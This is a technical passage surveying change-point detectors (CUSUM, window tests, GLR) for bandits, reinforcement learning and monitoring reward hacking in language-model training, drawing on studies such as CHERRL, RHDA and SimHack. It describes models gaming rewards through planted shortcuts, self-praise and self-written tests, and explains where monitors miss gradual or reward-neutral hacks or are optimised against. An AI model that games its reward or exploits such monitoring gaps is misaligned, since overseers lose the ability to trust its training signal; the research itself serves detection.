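Bandit algorithms with change detectors reserve some choices for exploration so that the agent samples every option regularly. If they reserve 5% and split it evenly between two options, each gets at least one sample per 40 choices on average.

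### Balancing exploration and delay

More exploration shortens the delay but wastes more choices on poor options. A rough calculation shows where the balance lies. Suppose the agent makes T choices, the rewards change S times, and the detector needs n samples of the changed option to raise an alarm. If the agent picks an option at random in a share α of its choices, it samples each option at a rate of at least α/K, so the alarm takes at most about nK/α choices. If a poor choice costs at most 1, the total loss is at most about

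αT + SnK/α.

The first term is the loss from exploration and the second is the loss from late detection. Their sum is smallest at α = √(SnK/T), where it is 2√(SnKT). For a million choices, five options, ten changes and n = 20, the best exploration share is about 3.2%, and the loss is at most about 63,000, or 6% of the choices. Avoiding false alarms for the whole run also requires n to grow roughly as log T, so the regret grows as √(SKT log T), excluding the loss from relearning after each restart.

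Published algorithms achieve much the same rate, each with a different detector:

- **CUSUM-UCB.** The algorithm of Liu and colleagues runs a two-sided CUSUM on each option and, after an alarm, discards the samples of that option only. Its regret is of order √(ST log(T/S)) for a fixed number of options, if the designer knows T and S in advance and uses them to set the threshold and the exploration share. In one of their simulations, the success rate of one option stayed fixed while that of the other switched between two values. CUSUM-UCB had lower regret than versions of UCB that discount old rewards or use only recent ones.
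- **M-UCB.** Cao, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit*, run an adjacent-window test on each option's latest samples, and an alarm on any option restarts all of them. They prove a regret of order √(MKT log T), where M is the number of periods between changes. On a public record of clicks on Yahoo! articles, M-UCB had lower regret than the algorithms they compared it with.
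- **GLR-klUCB.** Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*, run a GLR scan for bounded rewards on each option's samples. The designer does not have to specify the smallest change to detect. They prove a regret of order √(SKT log T) without knowing S, but only for "easy" problems, in which the changes are large enough and far enough apart to detect. In their simulations, the algorithm also performed well on problems outside this class.

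If the agent restarts only one option, it keeps useful knowledge about the others, but after a change that affects every option, it has to discover each difference separately. Restarting all of them suits such a change but wastes samples if only one option has changed.

The results are hard to transfer to reward monitoring because regret is the wrong measure for it. Missing a change adds no regret if the best option stays the best, but an operator may still need to know about the change. Bandit regret also uses the observed reward. If a corrupted sensor made one option appear better, the detector would raise an alarm, and the agent would restart and learn to prefer that option, so its regret would be low even though the true reward had fallen.

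### Testing more than the reward

When a monitor tracks only rewards, an agent's own learning can look like a change in its environment. According to Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, Canonaco and colleagues (2020) detect changes by combining a statistical test with importance sampling and adding a CUSUM-style layer on top. In general, importance sampling reweights recorded outcomes by how much more or less likely the current agent would be to take the same actions. This makes old and new rewards comparable, but adds noise if the agent's behaviour has changed a great deal. In Canonaco and colleagues' method, an alarm resets the state of the algorithm that adjusts the agent, so that the agent can adapt to the new conditions.

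Li, Shi and Wu (2022), in *Testing Stationarity And Change Point Detection In Reinforcement Learning*, test the optimal Q-function instead. For each situation s and action a, this function gives the expected total future reward of taking a in s and then acting as well as possible. It satisfies

Q(s, a) = average of [reward + γ × highest Q-value in the next situation],

where γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. A change in either the reward function or the way actions lead to new situations can therefore change Q. The test works retrospectively on recorded data and needs no new experience. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva explain that the estimated change point then determines which part of the record the agent should learn from.

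Because Q describes each situation separately, a different mix of situations does not change it. For example, if city drives become more common, the value of braking at a given junction stays the same. But monitoring Q requires much more data. The monitor needs a log of situations and actions, with enough examples of each kind to estimate Q both before and after the suspected change.

Model-based detectors check the environment's behaviour directly. If P₀ and P₁ give the probabilities of the next situation before and after the change, each step supplies a log-likelihood ratio,

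log [P₁(next situation | s, a) / P₀(next situation | s, a)],

which CUSUM can accumulate like any other score. Suppose that, in a maze like Lee and Shim's, the share of moves that go in the intended direction falls from 80% to 60%. The scores are the same as for an agent whose success rate falls by that amount, so a CUSUM with a threshold of 4 would take about 38 moves to detect the change. The total reward per episode would never reveal it.

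Such a detector requires a known model of the environment both before and after the change. Greenberg and Mannor note that an earlier method by Banerjee and colleagues, which detects changes and adjusts the agent's behaviour, assumes that the agent can observe the full state and that the transition probabilities are known. They consider these assumptions unrealistic for many practical problems. A learned model can replace a known one, as in Hong's experiments with robots, but its errors add to the noise.

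Testing the environment for changes would not have exposed the boat that circled the lagoon. The agent's behaviour changed when it learned to circle, but the water, the targets and the points for hitting them stayed the same, and so did the transition probabilities and the optimal Q-function. An operator who ran both kinds of monitor and saw a lasting rise in reward, with no detectable change in the environment or the reward function, would have reason to look at what the agent had learned to do.

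## Evidence from language-model training runs and output streams

Training is meant to raise reward, so there is no stable baseline while a language model is learning to exploit its reward function. A monitor has to separate a suspicious rise from the rise that the developers want.

### A baseline that rises by design

Suppose a model's mean reward per training step climbs from 0.4 towards 0.8, closing 1% of the remaining gap at each step, with random noise of standard deviation 0.02. An operator estimates the baseline from the first 30 steps, then starts a two-sided CUSUM with a slack of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, both in estimated standard deviations. The reward rises by about 0.1 during those 30 steps, which inflates the estimated standard deviation to about 0.035 and makes the detector less sensitive. The upper sum still typically passes the threshold about five steps later, even though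 training is proceeding normally.

Dropping the upper sum stops these alarms, but the detector then misses any exploit that raises reward. It also detects falls poorly, because the baseline is still based on the first 30 steps. Once the reward has reached 0.8, it would have to drop below about 0.44 before the lower sum tended to rise.

Comparing adjacent windows excludes early rewards as the windows move forward, but the result still depends on the slope of the learning curve. With two windows of 20 steps, the expected z in this example starts above 10 and stays above 3 until roughly step 165. A threshold high enough to avoid alarms during the steep early part would be too high to detect later jumps smaller than about three standard deviations.

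### What detrending can and cannot repair

The simplest way to remove a trend is to monitor the difference between each reward and the previous one. Let xₙ be the reward at step n, measured in standard deviations. A CUSUM that accumulates these differences with slack k is always equal to the largest value of

xₙ − xⱼ − k(n − j)

over all steps j up to n. The rewards in between cancel out, so the detector only compares the latest reward with a single earlier one. A lasting jump of one standard deviation adds 1 to this comparison however long it lasts, while the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of 1.4. Differencing removes the trend, but it also removes the accumulation of evidence that makes CUSUM useful.

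An operator can instead fit a curve to past rewards and monitor deviations from it. Even if reward rises in a straight line, a line fitted to 100 steps is typically off by 0.2 standard deviations at the end of the fit and by 0.53 after another 100 steps. The second error alone exceeds a slack of 0.5, so one of the two CUSUM sums starts to climb. Real learning curves also flatten, so later rewards fall below the line and cause false alarms for falling reward.

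Refitting the curve at every step keeps it accurate, but the curve then absorbs gradual changes. This matters because *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) reports that hacking tends to emerge gradually before it dominates. In one of its experiments, on the BigMath set of maths problems, hacking dominated by step 20, which would leave hardly any time to fit a curve.

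A third option is to subtract the average learning curve of earlier clean runs. This works for a curve of any shape, but runs differ. Suppose their levels vary around the average curve with a standard deviation half as large as the noise within a run. About a third of clean runs will then lie further from the average than a slack of 0.5 allows, and CUSUM will tend towards a false alarm in those runs. Larger training batches do not help, because they reduce the noise within runs but not the differences between them.

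Whatever the method, a rise that remains after detrending shows only that reward grew faster than expected, which may reflect skill or exploitation.

### Training runs with a known start of reward hacking

To measure how well a detector works during training, an experimenter has to know when the reward hacking began. Wang and colleagues built the test environment CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL) for this purpose. One language-model judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and this score is the clean reward. A second judge checks for one planted feature unrelated to quality and adds a bonus of 0.5 if the feature is present. The model trains on the sum, while the experimenters log the two parts separately.

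The planted features were certain words, a warm closing tone, self-praise and a fixed format. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with each feature on both VerInstruct, which tests instruction following, and HealthBench, which contains health questions. Six of these eight settings produced reward hacking. The exceptions were tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect the feature was too rare in those settings for the model to discover in time.

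The definition of onset combines two measurements at each training step:

- **Reward gap.** This is the average difference between the training reward and the clean reward. It has to reach 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12, which means that roughly 16%, 20% or 24% of the answers collect the bonus.
- **Shortcut prevalence.** This is the share of top-scoring answers that contain the planted feature. It has to reach 15%, 20%, 25% or 30%, and a step counts only if it has at least 20 top-scoring answers.

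Both measurements are averages over five steps, including the two after the current step, so an operator would have to wait two steps to calculate them during a live run. The first step at which both reach their thresholds is a candidate onset, and the most common of the 12 candidates is the reference onset.

Reference onsets ranged from step 68 to step 478. Hacking began early when the planted feature was about as common in good answers as in poor ones. In the three settings where the two rates were closest during the first 60 steps, onset came between steps 68 and 116. Self-praise was much less common in good answers than in poor ones, and its onset came at step 460 on HealthBench and step 478 on VerInstruct. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but early onsets can contaminate a monitor's baseline. A baseline taken from the first 100 steps would have contained hacked answers in two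 of the six runs.

Hacking also spread at different speeds. Its prevalence rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps with the planted words on HealthBench, but took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% with the planted format on VerInstruct. If the share among all answers grew at the same rates, the bonus raised the mean training reward by about 0.011 per step with the words and 0.0004 with the format. In the example above, ordinary learning initially raises the reward by 0.004 per step, so it could easily hide a shortcut that spreads as slowly as the format did.

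When a change is this slow, its onset step depends heavily on how onset is defined. In a separate analysis with heavier smoothing, the format's prevalence had already reached 20% at step 171, well before the reference onset at step 301.

The clean reward is a language model's judgement, and it differed by 0.095 on average from scores that two authors assigned by hand. This disagreement makes small changes in the clean reward hard to interpret, but it does not affect the reward gap, because the clean score appears in both rewards and cancels out. Hacking also lowered performance on separate tests. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after learning to praise itself.

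### Detectors that read the training log

Wang and colleagues also built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), a language model with tools for sampling answers, counting patterns and running its own calculations. It receives the prompts, answers, rubrics, step numbers and training rewards, but not the clean rewards or the planted feature. It typically compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about a shortcut, and searches the steps in between for the point where it became established.

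Two simpler monitors served as comparisons. Each read the model's reasoning and answers at 16 evenly spaced steps, with three examples per step and no memory between steps. One also received the training reward for each example.

| Setting | Reference onset | Range of candidates | RHDA | Reasoning monitor | Reasoning monitor with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 75 | Missed | Missed |
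| HealthBench, words | 91 | 91–95 | 86 | Missed | Missed |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 115–161 | 132 | 169 | 190 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 383 | 283 | 263 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 454 | Missed | Missed |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 482 | 332 | 290 |

The best version of RHDA had a total error of 120 steps over the six runs. Of these, 82 came from the format run, where its estimate fell within the range of candidates. Guessing the same step for all six runs would have given a total error of at least 964 steps, so RHDA extracted information from the logs. General-purpose coding agents given the same logs had total errors between 198 and 420 steps.

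Both reasoning monitors missed all three HealthBench runs. In the runs they detected, their total error was 217 steps without the rewards and 300 with them, so adding a reward to each isolated example brought no visible gain. The difference is not evidence that the rewards did harm, because the monitors' estimates typically had a standard deviation of more than 100 steps across repeated trials.

These results provide little evidence about how well a change-point detector would work. The reasoning monitor received rewards for 48 separate examples, whereas CUSUM would use the mean reward at every step. Wang and colleagues did not run CUSUM, a window test or any other change-point test on the reward curve. Their logs contain all the data needed for this comparison, which is the most relevant one to reward monitoring.

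Such a comparison would also need more runs without hacking. All six runs in the detector test contained hacking, so they can't be used to estimate RHDA's false-alarm rate either. The two settings without hacking could serve as a first check, but two runs without an alarm would still be consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 78% per run.

RHDA reads the completed log and can use answers from long after the onset, so its errors are not detection delays. It also sometimes found the right time but misidentified the shortcut. In the tone run, for example, it placed the onset to within seven steps but described the problem as padding with commentary. A developer who relied on that description might repair the wrong part of the reward function.

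### How much the onset varies between runs

A detector that works during training may stop being useful once developers act on its measurements. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that developers often use such measurements to stop training early or add them to the training objective. The measurements then come under optimisation pressure, and the model may learn to keep them looking normal.

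In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) instead try to predict the onset before training starts. They collected 325 runs in which small Qwen models learned to solve programming problems with a known loophole. In most runs, the model could earn the reward by passing a test function it had written itself. In the others, it could pass by hard-coding the answers to the examples in the prompt.

A program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing either the real tests or the loophole's weaker check, so a successful hack earned as much as a correct solution. Suppose half of a model's programs compile but pass neither check, and training turns them all into successful hacks. The mean reward rises by 1.5, just as it would if they had become correct. If hacks then replace correct solutions too, the mean reward stays the same, so this replacement is a proxy-symmetric change.

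Deng and colleagues define onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled programs are hacks. This is later than in CHERRL, where onset can come when about a fifth of the answers collect the bonus. Detection delays measured against the two definitions are not comparable, especially when a shortcut spreads slowly.

The onset of hacking depended on the order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem and the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update. More attempts tended to lead to an earlier onset, probably because the model was more likely to find the loophole. Starting with easy problems also led to earlier hacking than many other orders. Models that hacked more often before training did not necessarily have an earlier onset.

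Runs with identical settings also varied. Deng and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3-4B, ten times under each of eight recipes, then repeatedly used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five. The average error was 23.5% overall and 44.5% for the recipe that left the most hackable problems until last.

Their simulator did better, with an average error of 11.3%. It tracks the probability that each problem will produce a correct solution, a hack or some other failure, and uses past runs to estimate how each outcome changes these probabilities. They fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used no training runs of the larger model.

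One of the eight recipes had a low learning rate, and both methods predicted its onset with no error. Hacking probably seldom became dominant under that recipe, since Deng and colleagues record the final step as the onset in runs where it never does. Without that recipe, the simulator still has a lower average error (12.9%) than the five real runs (26.9%).

Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose four new orders for the same problems. In real training, the average onset of hacking was 96.6% later than with four standard orders. With so much variation, the learning curve from one recipe may be a poor reference for monitoring reward in another. A later onset also gives the monitor more time to raise a false alarm before hacking begins. SimHack can inform the choice of recipe, but they did not test a monitor of the reward stream, so their results do not show whether CUSUM would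 catch the hacking that remains.

### Quality scores in long conversations

Two studies apply change-point detectors to the outputs of trained language models rather than to training rewards. Şenol monitors quality scores across a conversation, and Itkin monitors signs of fabrication within a single answer.

Şenol's main experiment used conversations of 100 turns in which a model had to track something that changed, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses. Each turn had one correct answer. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each had 30 conversations. Their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions did not become harder. When the model received a correct summary of the current state instead of the conversation so far, accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was between 65% and 71%.

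Şenol tested the detectors CUSUM, Page–Hinkley, ADWIN, DDM and EWMA. EWMA raises an alarm when an exponentially weighted moving average moves too far from its normal level. In the main analysis, the detectors monitored the average of the last 20 values of each quality score. The scores included accuracy, agreement between repeated answers, similarity of their wording, and coherence, which measures how rarely consecutive reasoning steps contradict each other.

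Each threshold was the most sensitive setting that raised a false alarm in at most 5% of streams without a planned change. A detection counted only if it came within 33 turns of a planned increase or decrease in difficulty. An alarm counted as an early warning only if it also came before the accuracy alarm, maintained its false-alarm rate, and worked across models.

No detector met this standard:

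- **Conversations with the full history.** Accuracy collapsed even in the conversations meant to supply the normal baseline. In most configurations, no threshold for the accuracy score could keep false alarms to 5%. The other scores revealed at most 11% of the planned changes.
- **Conversations with the correct summary.** This removed the early collapse and left only the planned changes. With settings developed on GPT-4o-mini, CUSUM on accuracy detected 6 of 18 changes with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. A simple threshold on coherence signalled in 11 and 16 of the 18 conversations, but also in 6 and 3 of the 12 without a planned change.
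- **Short maths tasks.** In a replay of an earlier experiment, the best configuration detected 6.7% of changes, barely more than the 5% of streams in which false alarms were acceptable.

The setup partly explains this failure. The monitor had to fill a 20-turn window and then ignored the first 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. ADWIN never raised an alarm because its code omitted part of the threshold formula, but Şenol reports that correcting the formula did not change any conclusions.

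A later CUSUM without the averaging window did better. It used turns 1 to 30 as its baseline and, when monitoring accuracy, detected the change in 13, 14 and 15 of 18 conversations. With Llama, it also raised accuracy alarms in 3 of 12 conversations without a planned change. Accuracy would seldom be known in a deployed system. Coherence can be monitored without correct answers, but the detector then found only 5, 5 and 8 changes, usually after the accuracy alarm.

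Some quality scores moved in a misleading direction. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with the full history fell from 61% to 8%, the similarity of its repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The model was consistently repeating the same wrong account of the budget or stock. Şenol concludes that the tested scores and detectors gave no robust early warning, and recommends storing the task's state outside the conversation and monitoring many conversations together.

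### Reacting to the first fabricated word

A language model "hallucinates" when it states something false or unsupported as fact. Itkin treats the first hallucinated token in an answer as a change point. The experiment used 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which people marked the hallucinated passages. Of these answers, 943 contained at least one such passage. Each token had 33 measurements, such as the probability the model assigned to it and whether the text contradicted its source.

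Itkin set every detector to average one false alarm per 100 tokens.

| Detector | Mean delay among detected cases, in tokens | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score for each token | 30.8 | 31% |
| Nonlinear score for each token | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network, alarm on its current output | 13.4 | 30% |
| Learned CUSUM on the recurrent network's output | 11.5 | 24% |

The learned CUSUM replaces the log-likelihood ratio with the output of a recurrent network, which processes tokens in order and carries information forward. An ordinary CUSUM, which assumed that all 33 measurements were normally distributed and independent of one another, took about 41 tokens.

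The learned CUSUM's average detection delay was 19 tokens shorter than the linear score's. The nonlinear per-token score accounts for about 13 of those tokens, accumulation for 4.5, and the recurrent network's use of context for the remaining two, which could be due to chance. But the learned CUSUM detected the fewest cases in the table, and its average delay is several times longer when misses are counted.

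One false alarm per 100 tokens is a high rate, since the answers average about 126 tokens. Suppose a detector raised alarms at random at this rate in an answer with 50 tokens before the hallucination and 70 after its start. Its first alarm would come after the start in about 30% of cases, with an average delay of 31 tokens. The linear score's figures are almost the same. The learned CUSUM is much faster than chance when it succeeds, but its detection rate of 24% is unimpressive.

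Itkin also tested a GLR version, which looks for a shift in any direction among the 64 numbers in the recurrent network's internal state. It detected 22% of cases, with an average delay of 66 tokens including misses. In the same test, the learned CUSUM detected 31%, with an average delay of 56 tokens. Using the original 33 measurements, the GLR version detected only 2%.

The GLR detector did worse because each extra dimension adds noise. In a single comparison with a 1% false-alarm rate, a test for a shift in any of 64 dimensions needs more than four times as much evidence as a test for a shift in a known direction. A further problem was that hallucination changed the spread of the original measurements much more than their averages.

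### The gap to the theoretical limit

Itkin takes the theoretical limit on delay from Lorden's lower bound, which has the same form as the limit in Lai's theorem. At this false-alarm rate, the limit is about log(100)/3.5, or 1.3 tokens, where 3.5 is Itkin's estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the measurements for hallucinated and normal tokens. A different estimation method gave 2.8, which raises the limit to 1.6 tokens. These limits are rough guides because the bound holds only for very rare false alarms and the calculation assumes independent tokens.

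The learned CUSUM's delay of 11.5 tokens is about nine times this limit. To explain the gap, Itkin derives an approximate delay for any score:

delay ≈ log(average run length) / I, where I ≈ 2m²/σ².

Here m is half the difference between the average scores for hallucinated and normal tokens, and σ is the standard deviation of the score for normal tokens. The formula for I assumes that the scores are roughly normally distributed. If rewards are normally distributed and their mean shifts by d, m is d/2, so I equals d²/(2σ²), as in the earlier CUSUM formula.

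The measured value of I was 0.78, compared with the 3.5 available, a reduction by a factor of 4.5. This alone would lengthen the delay to 5.9 tokens. Strong correlation between neighbouring scores accounts for the remaining factor of about two. The standard correction for correlation predicts a delay of 126 tokens, which is far too long because the correction describes detectors that accumulate evidence for much longer than this one does.

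Multiplying every score by a constant leaves I unchanged, since m and σ scale by the same factor. Changing the shape of the score improved I by only 12%. Itkin also added a measurement of how often repeated answers contradicted each other, which carried extra information but did not make the detector faster.

### What carries over to training rewards

Şenol's lack of evidence in a single conversation is less of a problem in training, because each training step supplies many answers. For a window average of n independent successes and failures, Şenol derives the smallest drop that a test can reliably detect:

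drop = (1.64σ₀ + 0.84σ₁)/√n.

Here σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single outcome before and after the drop. The formula assumes a 5% false-alarm rate for one test and an 80% chance of detection. If the success rate starts at 80%, the smallest drop detectable in 20 turns of one conversation is 24 percentage points. Deng and colleagues usually sampled 256 programs per training step, so 20 steps supply 5,120. The smallest detectable drop would be 1.4 points if all the programs were independent, and about 6 points if the 16 attempts at each problem always succeeded or failed together. Random noise would therefore seldom be the main obstacle to detection in a run of that size.

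The lack of a clean baseline does carry over. Şenol's conversations deteriorated from the first turns, and hacking in CHERRL sometimes began within the first 100 steps. A longer baseline reduces random error but is more likely to include the problem the monitor is meant to detect. Some settings also failed to transfer from GPT-4o-mini to other models, which is a reason to recalibrate a reward monitor for each model and recipe.

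The learned CUSUM is harder to transfer because Itkin trained it on passages that people had labelled as hallucinated, and an unsupervised reward monitor has no such labels. Logs from CHERRL could supply them for planted shortcuts, but a detector trained on self-praise or certain words might not recognise other kinds of shortcut.

Itkin's detection delays do not translate into training steps either. Hallucinated passages last about 11 tokens on average, and the learned CUSUM typically raises its alarm when the passage is about to end. A successful exploit tends to persist because training keeps rewarding it, so a reward monitor has more time to accumulate evidence. That time helps only if the exploit changes the reward differently from ordinary learning. In Deng and colleagues' programming tasks, a successful hack and a correct solution earned the same 3.5 points, so a monitor would need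 the results of the real tests to distinguish them.
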